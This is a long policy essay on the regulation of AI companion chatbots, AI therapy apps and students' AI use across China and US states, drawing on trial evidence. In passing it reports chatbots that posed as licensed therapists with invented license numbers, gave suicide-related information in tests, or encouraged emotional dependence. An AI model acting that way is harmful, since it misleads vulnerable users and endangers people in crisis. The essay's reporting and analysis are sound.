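A provider must send regulators a safety assessment before launching a service, and another when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this and can refuse or remove the app. Advocates of use-based regulation recommend this kind of choke point. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines reach only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results. A company the size of ByteDance has much more to lose from an order to suspend the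 service.

### How California and New York differ

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records final votes on SB 243 of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Services that imitate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple conversations | Systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters |
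| Reminders | That it is AI; a time reminder every two hours | That it is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, a reminder to take a break every three hours | That it is not human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact | Follow a published protocol and refer the user to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect the risk and refer the user to a crisis service |
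| Maximum penalty | About $30,000, or suspension of the service | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | $15,000 a day |
| Who enforces it | Government agencies | Injured users, in court | The state attorney general |

New York's definition is the narrowest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), it covers only systems with all three listed features, so a chatbot that discusses feelings only when the user raises them may fall outside it. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) excludes bots that companies use "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that also gives advice about a breakup would not clearly qualify for that exclusion.

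California's main innovation is the right to sue, so enforcement does not depend on a busy government office. Suppose a company knows that a user is 15 and lets her talk to a chatbot for four hours a day for 100 days without a single reminder. She would have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, which could be difficult. If she did, and the court counted each missed reminder as a violation, the minimum award would be $100,000.

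New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general and uses the fines to fund suicide prevention. Two days of its daily penalties could equal China's largest fine. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though the reports will not show whether those referrals helped.

Neither California nor New York prohibits companies from making adults dependent on their chatbots. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and* (2026) considers this the main gap in American law, because a chatbot can harm people by making them dependent without mentioning suicide or pretending to be human. From January 2027, Oregon and Washington will ban some manipulative tactics, such as a chatbot acting as if the user had abandoned it, but only when the user is a minor.

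### What the trials found

Lawmakers in all three places acted before researchers knew much about long-term effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment, a four-week randomized trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and sent more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing.

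At first, the voice versions seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The clearest pattern was that, under every condition, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

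The researchers assigned the voice and the topics, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the average participant would have been better off without one.

The evidence for short-term relief is stronger. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, another group led by De Freitas compared talking to a companion chatbot with other ways of spending the same time. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who used one daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) cites a Stanford study in which 3 percent of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily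 stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study relied on self-reports, but if even some of them were right, the benefit was large.

Longer experiments have been less encouraging. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. People became most attached to a chatbot that did so moderately. A month of regular use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

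In a 2026 trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-year university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, text a supportive chatbot or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. The students who texted each other became less lonely, but the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. So the value of a companion chatbot probably depends on what it replaces. It may benefit a widower who would otherwise watch television but leave a student worse off if it takes the place of talking to classmates.

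*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, published in April 2026. The study also found that companions can ease loneliness, but it linked long-term use to more anxiety and depression. Here too, the people who kept using the chatbot may have been those whose mental health was already getting worse.

Average results can hide what happens to the heaviest users. In 2025 OpenAI analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. That October the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 participants would include one or two such users.

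China's two-hour reminder is aimed at roughly the right group, since few casual users talk to a chatbot for two hours without stopping. It is less clear whether the reminder will help these heavy users. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeated reminders could backfire. Most people who love a chatbot already know that it is software, and reminding an isolated person of this may only make them feel more alone.

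### Assistants that become companions

People also form attachments to products that are not marketed as companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some users described losing a friend. ChatGPT is a general assistant that people use for homework, recipes and computer code, but they can also discuss personal matters, such as a divorce, in the same conversation.

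Declared purposes can't solve this version of the general-purpose problem, because a company can truthfully advertise a work assistant and some of its customers will still come to depend on it emotionally. Under China's measures, such a product loses its exemption once it offers ongoing emotional interaction, but the text does not specify when that happens.

Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps draft technical standards. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, the results affect its answers, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style." The test's advantage is that it depends on what a product does, whatever its maker calls it. But a good assistant that notices a user is upset and responds gently would meet the first two criteria, so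 the rules could cover nearly every popular chatbot.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the measures define their key concepts too loosely and do not make clear which companies they bind. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help where one company runs the companion app and another supplies the model behind it.

In the United States, McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have pushed for wording in state bills that would exempt some of their key products. If lawmakers exempt general assistants, the laws will not cover the chatbots with the most users. Including them is more burdensome, because a company that makes a tool for writing emails may have to prepare for suicidal customers. But it makes more sense, because people in despair talk to whatever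 chatbot they already use.

### Detecting dependence means reading the conversation

A provider can't tell whether a user has become dependent without analyzing what the person writes, when and for how long. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may have to keep chat records and draw sensitive conclusions about users' mental health, which could conflict with privacy law. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not define the term.

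Detectors of dependence also make errors. If 1,500 of a service's 1 million users (0.15 percent) were seriously dependent, a very good detector might catch 95 percent of them and wrongly flag only 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly identify 1,425 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so only about one in eight of the people it flagged would be seriously dependent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does next. A pop-up would slightly annoy the other seven, but a call to a relative could expose an affair, a sexual orientation or a conversation about abuse by that same relative. China's measures roughly follow this logic, since signs of dependence lead only to a notice and the provider contacts someone only when it detects grave danger. Even so, a teenager whose guardian caused the crisis has reason to fear the alert.

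The measures let users delete their chat history and require companies to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. But providers must also keep logs and cooperate with official inspections, and the same rules ban politically unacceptable content, so users can't be confident that what they tell a companion will stay private.

A simpler approach would put more weight on rules about design. An inspector can test an app with invented users to check whether it lets people leave and whether it sends them pleas to return, without reading any real person's conversations. Such rules would miss some people in danger, so they could not replace a suicide protocol, but they would address some of the ways companies encourage dependence.

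### What the Chinese platforms did

China's largest platforms shut down their companion features without waiting to learn what the measures would allow. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30. ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of Doubao and Qwen on July 15, the day the measures took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them had created companions. Users had about ten days' notice.

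The measures did not require any of this for adults. A company could have kept its custom characters, filed an assessment and added the reminders. For a company whose general assistant had hundreds of millions of users, dropping a side feature was presumably easier than proving that the feature did not create dependence. The general assistants stayed online, and people can still confide in them.

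ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app, and gave them until October 15 to move their data before deleting it. Other companion apps reported an influx of users and began asking for identification. So part of the demand has moved from general assistants to apps built around emotional attachment. That could be an improvement if regulators watch those apps closely, but Just Security found that in Maoxiang's privacy policy as of July, the company still said only that it "may" verify a user's age. In the app's mode for minors, only four characters remain, all of them teachers or tutors.

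Chinese officials had acted against companion apps before. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the company behind the chat app Zhumengdao over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. Enforcement in the United States has been more limited. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about companion chatbots in September 2025, but nearly a year later the inquiry had not produced a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action. Lawsuits had more visible effects. In November 2025 Character.AI, which faced suits from the families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

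### The users who lost someone

Some Chinese users experienced the shutdown as a bereavement. Some had modeled a companion on a dead relative or partner and spent years training it to speak like them. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) describes one woman who complained that other people called her melodramatic when she talked about her misfortunes, and that only AI had listened. Another said that her companion remembered everything about her, including her favorite food. Zhang, who has tried AI relationships, adds that they are fun. In a role-play, a user can be an emperor's only concubine or meet a lost love after 20 years.

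Older people have other reasons. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, told Beijing Review that her AI speaker never gets impatient when her poor memory makes her repeat a question. She said her children have their own lives and she feels more at ease with the speaker around. The regulators partly agree, since the measures encourage companies to develop AI companionship for the elderly.

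These users have a strong case against the way the change happened. If emotional dependence is dangerous, then cutting off dependent people in ten days is dangerous too. The measures require providers to announce in advance that they are ending a service. To account for users' attachment, they should also have set a minimum notice period and required providers to help users through the loss.

Their case against the rule itself is weaker but still reasonable. An adult who freely chooses a companion imposes it on nobody, unlike an employer that screens applicants with AI. If wellbeing consists of good experiences, a companion that comforts someone every evening improves that person's life. The usual reply is that the company has designed the product to be hard to give up, so continued use is poor evidence that it is good for the user. That justifies banning manipulative design, but not taking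 companions away from adults who are content with them. The Chinese measures, as written, do not take them away.

### Marriage and births

Another suspicion about China's measures is that they serve the state's interest in marriage and births. A person who is happy with a virtual boyfriend may be less likely to look for a husband. Marriage registrations fell by about a fifth in 2024, to 6.1 million, and the population has been shrinking since 2022.

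The text gives this theory little support. It does not mention marriage, births or fertility. Its only outright ban on virtual partners protects minors, who are years away from the legal age of marriage, 22 for men and 20 for women. A government that wanted to push single adults into marriage would have banned virtual partners for adults. Singer and Sheehan trace the draft to China's long campaign against young people's addiction to games and the internet, and to American cases in which families blamed chatbots for suicides. An official of the Cyberspace Administration also cited concerns about mental wellbeing, according to CGTN (2026).

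The theory has some basis, because the ban on replacing social contact covers adults and would suit a government that wants more couples. But a benefit to the state is weak evidence of its motive, and concern about loneliness would lead to the same rule. The two aims would call for different treatment of a single woman of 40 who has good friends, does not want to marry and enjoys an AI lover in the evenings. A rule meant to protect her wellbeing would let her continue. If regulators began to treat such users as dependent, the theory would become much more credible.

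### Barring minors altogether

China bans virtual partners and relatives for minors but allows other companions with parental consent or in a restricted mode. Several American proposals would go further. California's legislature passed one in 2025, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a total ban, and signed SB 243 instead. In September 2026 he signed further child safety laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

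New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, S 9051, in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), it would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's title is narrower and refers to companions that use features "considered unsafe for minors," so a company might comply by removing those features. The bill cannot become law without action by the governor.

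In Congress, the best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 with support from both parties. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. More bills followed in 2026. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal standards for chatbots that children use. A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would bar romantic interactions with children without banning companions in general.

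The House passed its own package of online safety measures for children on June 29, 2026, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals covering chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless." Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

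The case for a ban is that adolescents are still learning how to handle conflict and rejection, and a companion that always agrees gives them little practice. In a 2025 Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, more than one in five reported wanting conversation only with AI and none with real people. The survey can't show that AI caused this preference, but the number is worrying. Some individual cases are terrible. McQue describes a girl in Colorado who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

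Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that bans and age checks did not work for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls help least when a child's parents are absent or are the problem, and these children may be the most likely to seek out a companion chatbot. But a ban would remove whatever comfort they get from one.

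Enforcement would also be difficult. To keep children out, a company must check every user's age, so adults would have to identify themselves before discussing private troubles. China already ties many accounts to a phone number or national ID, and minors there still get in by registering with an adult's details. A teenager with a decent computer can run an open-weight model at home, where no company checks their age.

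The long trials enrolled adults and university students, so they do not settle the matter for younger teenagers. Until researchers have studied that group, a narrower rule is easier to defend than a complete ban. For example, China's prohibition on virtual partners and relatives for minors targets the features most likely to create attachment, but still lets a 15-year-old ask a chatbot how to apologize to a friend.

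## Chatbots offered as therapy

In Illinois, a general AI assistant can talk a user through a divorce, but a company that offers the same conversation as therapy risks a fine. Several states have passed similar laws since 2025, even though a randomized trial that year found that a therapy chatbot relieved symptoms of depression.

### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on August 1, 2025. It defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. Only a licensed professional may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public, so a company cannot sell them through an app. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation and depend partly on how much harm resulted.

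The act also bars therapists from letting AI make independent decisions about therapy, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists can still use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims, prepare notes and find referrals. Before they use it with a recorded or transcribed session, they must tell the client in writing what the AI will be used for and get specific consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

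The act exempts religious counseling and peer support, as well as self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It has no exemption for a chatbot that has succeeded in a clinical trial or that federal regulators have authorized.

The law firm Baker Botts, in *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy*, advises developers not to market a product as "therapy" unless it is intended only for use under a licensed professional's supervision. A developer could follow that advice by rewriting its advertisements without changing the software.

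### Nevada and Utah

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), which took full effect in July 2025, bars AI companies from stating or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care, and from programming a system to call itself a therapist. Companies also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Violations cost up to $15,000 each. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, and public schools may not use it to replace counselors. The law also requires the state to publish advice for people who turn to AI for relief from a mental health condition, so legislators evidently expected people to keep doing so.

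Nevada's exemption for self-help covers advertisements and statements about self-help products, but it may not cover a chatbot programmed to deliver therapy under another name. A general assistant faces less legal risk because nobody programmed it specifically for care.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) cover chatbots whose conversations resemble confidential sessions with a therapist, if the supplier says they can help with mental health conditions or "a reasonable person would believe" that they can. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the law just by leaving its product's purpose unstated. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the supplier may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising. Fines reach $2,500 per violation.

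Utah also gives suppliers a defense against the charge of practicing without a license. To qualify, a supplier must file a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot and how the company responds to users in immediate danger. It must also describe testing to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding but hard to verify without an agreed figure for the risk of ordinary therapy. The law also does not require the state to check the tests before launch.

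### The laws of 2026 and the first enforcement

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed restrictions in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed these seven states in November. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), which an app maker published in October, lists six. It includes Utah but not Colorado or Maine, and leaves out any law that Moen could not read in an official source.

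State bans on AI therapy chatbots differ considerably, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) shows. Tennessee prohibits only AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, so a chatbot that makes no such claim can still offer exercises for depression. Vermont forbids AI to deliver mental health services independently. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law is similar to Illinois's and takes effect in January 2027.

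California's legislature passed a ban 74–1 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he considered the restrictions too broad, especially a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. He did sign AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and applies medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots.

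The best-known enforcement cases concern false credentials. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that claimed to be licensed. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, then found that chatbots on five other sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to create the doctor by typing a description, which makes it harder to decide whether the company or the user made the claim.

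The Consumer Federation of America complained to every state and the Federal Trade Commission about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, some of which falsely promised confidentiality. By October 2026, Character.AI's parent company was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the company's assets, which include users' private conversations about their mental health, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

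Illinois relies on complaints from the public to find violations of its AI therapy ban. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the makers of Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in the state while waiting for clarity about the rules. Regulators can easily learn about an advertised product like Ash through complaints, but they will rarely learn about a private conversation with a general assistant, especially if the user is happy with it.

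### How a claim turns software into a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on what a company says about its product. The process has several steps:

1. Federal law defines a medical device as, among other things, a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software can qualify.
2. The FDA judges the maker's intent from outward evidence, mainly its labels, advertisements and public statements, but also the product's design and how the company sells it. An app advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore a device.
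3. The agency puts the device in one of three classes according to its risk. Software that delivers behavioral therapy for psychiatric disorders is usually in the middle class.
4. The maker of a new type of device in that class must show that its probable benefits outweigh its risks. If a similar device is already on the market, the maker can instead show that its own is substantially equivalent.
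5. Once the device is on sale, the maker must register it, maintain quality controls and report deaths and serious injuries. Registration alone only puts a product on a list and does not mean that the FDA has approved it.

The FDA created the category for behavioral therapy software in 2017, when it authorized reSET, an app for people with substance use disorders. Such software needs clinical data and a prescription, and it supplements care from a clinician. In 2024 the agency cleared Rejoyn, an app for people already taking medication for depression. Both apps deliver prepared lessons or exercises instead of open-ended conversation.

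Device law contains a benefit test, since a safe product that does nothing for the patient should fail. This test is narrower than Norway's test for genetically modified organisms because it covers only patients, not the rest of society.

A company can avoid all this by describing its app as a general wellness product. A 2016 federal law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease, and FDA guidance also exempts other low-risk wellness products. An app sold for relaxation or stress relief therefore needs no trial, even if it runs on the same software as one sold to treat an anxiety disorder.

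Calling a product a wellness tool does not always exempt it from FDA regulation. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, rejecting its argument that the blood pressure estimates from its wristband were a wellness feature. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to let some such wearables qualify as wellness products if their makers avoid medical claims. The revision mainly concerns sensors, but it shows the agency extending the wellness label to more products.

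### The FDA and generative AI

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then versions that were available without a prescription, made diagnoses, or treated children. Its members were more cautious about versions that no clinician supervised.

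Generative chatbots pose a particular difficulty because they can change after a trial. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took down Tessa, a chatbot whose original scripted version had helped women at risk of eating disorders in a randomized trial. The company running it had added generative AI, and Tessa gave some users advice on losing weight. The trial was sound, but it had tested a different version from the one people were using.

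In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot program that includes devices for behavioral health. Selected companies can supply certain digital devices to patients in a Medicare program without first getting authorization, while they collect data on the results. This arrangement resembles the provisional approvals that Norway now allows, and it would suit a chatbot better than a single decision based on one version of the product.

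The cost of authorization can also drive cautious companies out of the market. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, partly blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements and the lack of a clear regulatory path for products based on large language models.

### The Therabot trial

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues developed at Dartmouth College. The trial, published in March 2025, enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

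Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group, on a scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks the reductions were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. The depression score is based on how often people report feeling hopeless, sleeping badly or finding no pleasure in things, so these results are evidence about wellbeing and not just about how much people used the app.

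The waiting group's results suggest that about two-fifths of the four-week improvement in depression would have happened anyway. Comparison with a waiting list can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people who expect treatment later may make less effort to feel better now. When researchers tested Rejoyn against a sham app, patients using the sham also improved considerably, and the real app's advantage was modest.

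Staff also supervised Therabot closely. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and staff reviewed the chatbot's messages after it sent them. Staff intervened 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. At that rate, an app with 100,000 similar users would need about 26,000 interventions in four weeks. Illinois would forbid therapists to offer Therabot even with this supervision, because the chatbot communicates directly with clients.

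Other studies from 2025 leave it unclear how well such products work. A trial of 104 women with anxiety in war-torn parts of Ukraine compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists. Anxiety fell by 30 to 35 percent in the chatbot group and by 45 to 50 percent in the therapist group. That suggests a therapist is better, but the chatbot group also improved, and many people do not have a therapist. A study of 305 people who used Ash also reported less depression and anxiety, but it had no comparison group.

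### Unsafe answers in a crisis

In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to messages that suggest delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. One message combined news of a job loss with a request for information that could help with a suicide attempt, and some chatbots supplied it. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to the same kinds of messages 93 percent of the time, compared with less than 60 percent for commercial therapy bots.

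Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, asked three general assistants 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions clinicians considered most dangerous, but the assistants were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Tests of single questions may also overstate a system's safety. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which are common among people in distress.

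Developers have since released better models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model handled 91 percent of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm as intended, up from 77 percent. The company also estimated that roughly 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with its chatbot, which was not offered as therapy. Failures were presumably rarer in practice than in the tests, but even a 1 percent failure rate would affect about 12,000 of these users a week.

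### The same reply from three products

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has barely slept since losing her job and that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot expresses concern, asks directly whether she is thinking about suicide, gives her the number of a crisis line and suggests that she call her sister. A general assistant, a wellness app sold for stress, or a hypothetical chatbot authorized by the FDA for depression could each give exactly this reply.

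| Rule | Authorized device | Wellness app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Legal for the patients it is authorized to treat; the maker must report serious injuries | No review if the product is low-risk and its maker claims only to help with stress | No device rules if its maker makes no medical claims |
| Illinois | Illegal, even if a therapist supervises it | Probably legal as self-help, if it does not purport to be therapy | Probably legal, if nobody offers it as therapy |
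| Nevada | Illegal | Uncertain, if its maker programmed it to deliver therapy | Legal, if the company does not present it as a therapist |
| Utah | Legal, with disclosure and privacy duties | The same duties, if a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition | Usually no duties, unless a reasonable person would expect such help |

The FDA could argue that an app that talks to suicidal users is not low-risk, whatever its advertisements claim, but the agency would first have to learn about the conversations. Federal law overrides some state rules on medical devices, but it is unclear whether federal law would protect an authorized chatbot in Illinois or Nevada. If it did not, those states would forbid the only one of the three products that had shown regulators evidence of benefit. Laws such as New York's companion rules might require the other two products to refer the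 woman to a crisis service, but only if those products met the definition of a companion.

### Whether a ban removes help

Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Padilla, who wrote the vetoed bill, sees the shortage as a reason to protect people who turn to chatbots, while opponents of bans think it justifies giving those people access to better chatbots. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. A RAND survey in 2025 found that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those users found it helpful.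 Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a trial, but many of these users may have had nobody else to ask.

The bans remove less help than these critics suggest, because anyone with a phone can still use a general assistant. But the help they do remove may be better than what remains. *Illinois follows Nevada prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* points out that the two states' laws also cover models that developers have specially trained and shown to follow accepted clinical practice. A person who loses access to one of these models may go back to an assistant that no clinician helped design.

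Defenders of the bans can reply that a product's declared purpose is the only thing a regulator can check before someone is hurt. Officials can read an advertisement, but they can't predict which private conversations will go wrong. The law has long treated human advisers the same way, reserving the title of psychologist for people with a license while leaving friends free to comfort each other. Claiming to offer therapy can also itself cause harm, because people who believe they are already in therapy may stop looking for a therapist. Colorado's sponsors similarly warned in *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* that patients can mistake a chatbot for legitimate therapy.

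This is a convincing case against false titles and invented license numbers, but it does not justify banning an honestly labeled chatbot supported by trial evidence. Regulators can also check more than a chatbot's declared purpose in advance. The FDA can demand a trial, and a state can test any popular chatbot, whatever its label, with messages from invented users in distress. Checking only the label is cheaper, but it misses the general assistants that many people in crisis use. Compensation after harm is also uncertain. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that many states had considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed by the middle of the year.

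States could keep their bans on false credentials, require every widely used chatbot to pass a crisis test, and exempt products that the FDA has authorized. In Illinois, the exemption would give companies a reason to pay for a clinical trial. Under current law, a company that proves its chatbot treats depression still cannot offer it there, while a competitor that calls its product self-help probably can.

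## Student use of AI in schools

The difference between output and benefit is clearer in school work than in most uses of AI. A 13-year-old's essay on the French Revolution is of little use to anyone else. Teachers assign it because the student learns by writing it, so a student who has a chatbot write it loses that benefit, even if the essay is better. Researchers can measure what the student has learned by giving a test without the chatbot.

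### The bans in New York City and Los Angeles

On September 2, 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on students' use of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. It covers students from 2-K, a program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) reports that the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the city's public school students. Students in all grades are barred from using companion chatbots.

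Up to 50,000 high school students may join five pilot programs under a trained teacher's supervision. One program, Quill, helps them find evidence in a text and is limited to 15 minutes a week. All high school students will take two 45-minute lessons a year on AI's risks and biases. The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities who use assistive technology, students learning English, and career programs such as computer science.

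Los Angeles went further the same day and blocked generative AI for students of all ages on district laptops and tablets. *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (Dale, 2026) estimates that the block affects 378,000 students. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The block lasts for the 2026–27 school year, while a committee prepares recommendations.

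New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own." He added that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, transcript, 2026). He also mentioned students' privacy. Los Angeles officials were less specific, describing AI as an emerging technology and promising to keep teaching and learning at the center of their decision.

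*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that both districts had already blocked ChatGPT once, within weeks of its release in late 2022, then softened their position during 2023. In March 2026 New York gave student use of AI a "yellow light," telling teachers to be cautious but leaving much unclear. Thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium instead, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. The idea is spreading to Chicago, where school board candidates are signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports.

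New York enforces its rule mainly through purchasing. It is switching off the AI in more than 38 products, or dropping the products if their AI cannot be switched off. Mamdani named no penalty for students or teachers who break the rule, and said the city would trust its principals and teachers to follow it. Los Angeles relies on a web filter called Lightspeed, which blocks any site or app that it categorizes as an AI tool. The filter works on a student's own computer only if the student signs in with a district profile.

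Neither method covers everything. Google Search now puts an AI summary above its results, and Los Angeles can only tell students not to interact with it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) cites Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, who expects disputes over tools that the policy's writers didn't consider. Translation apps and slide design software, for example, may also contain generative AI.

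### Better practice, worse exams

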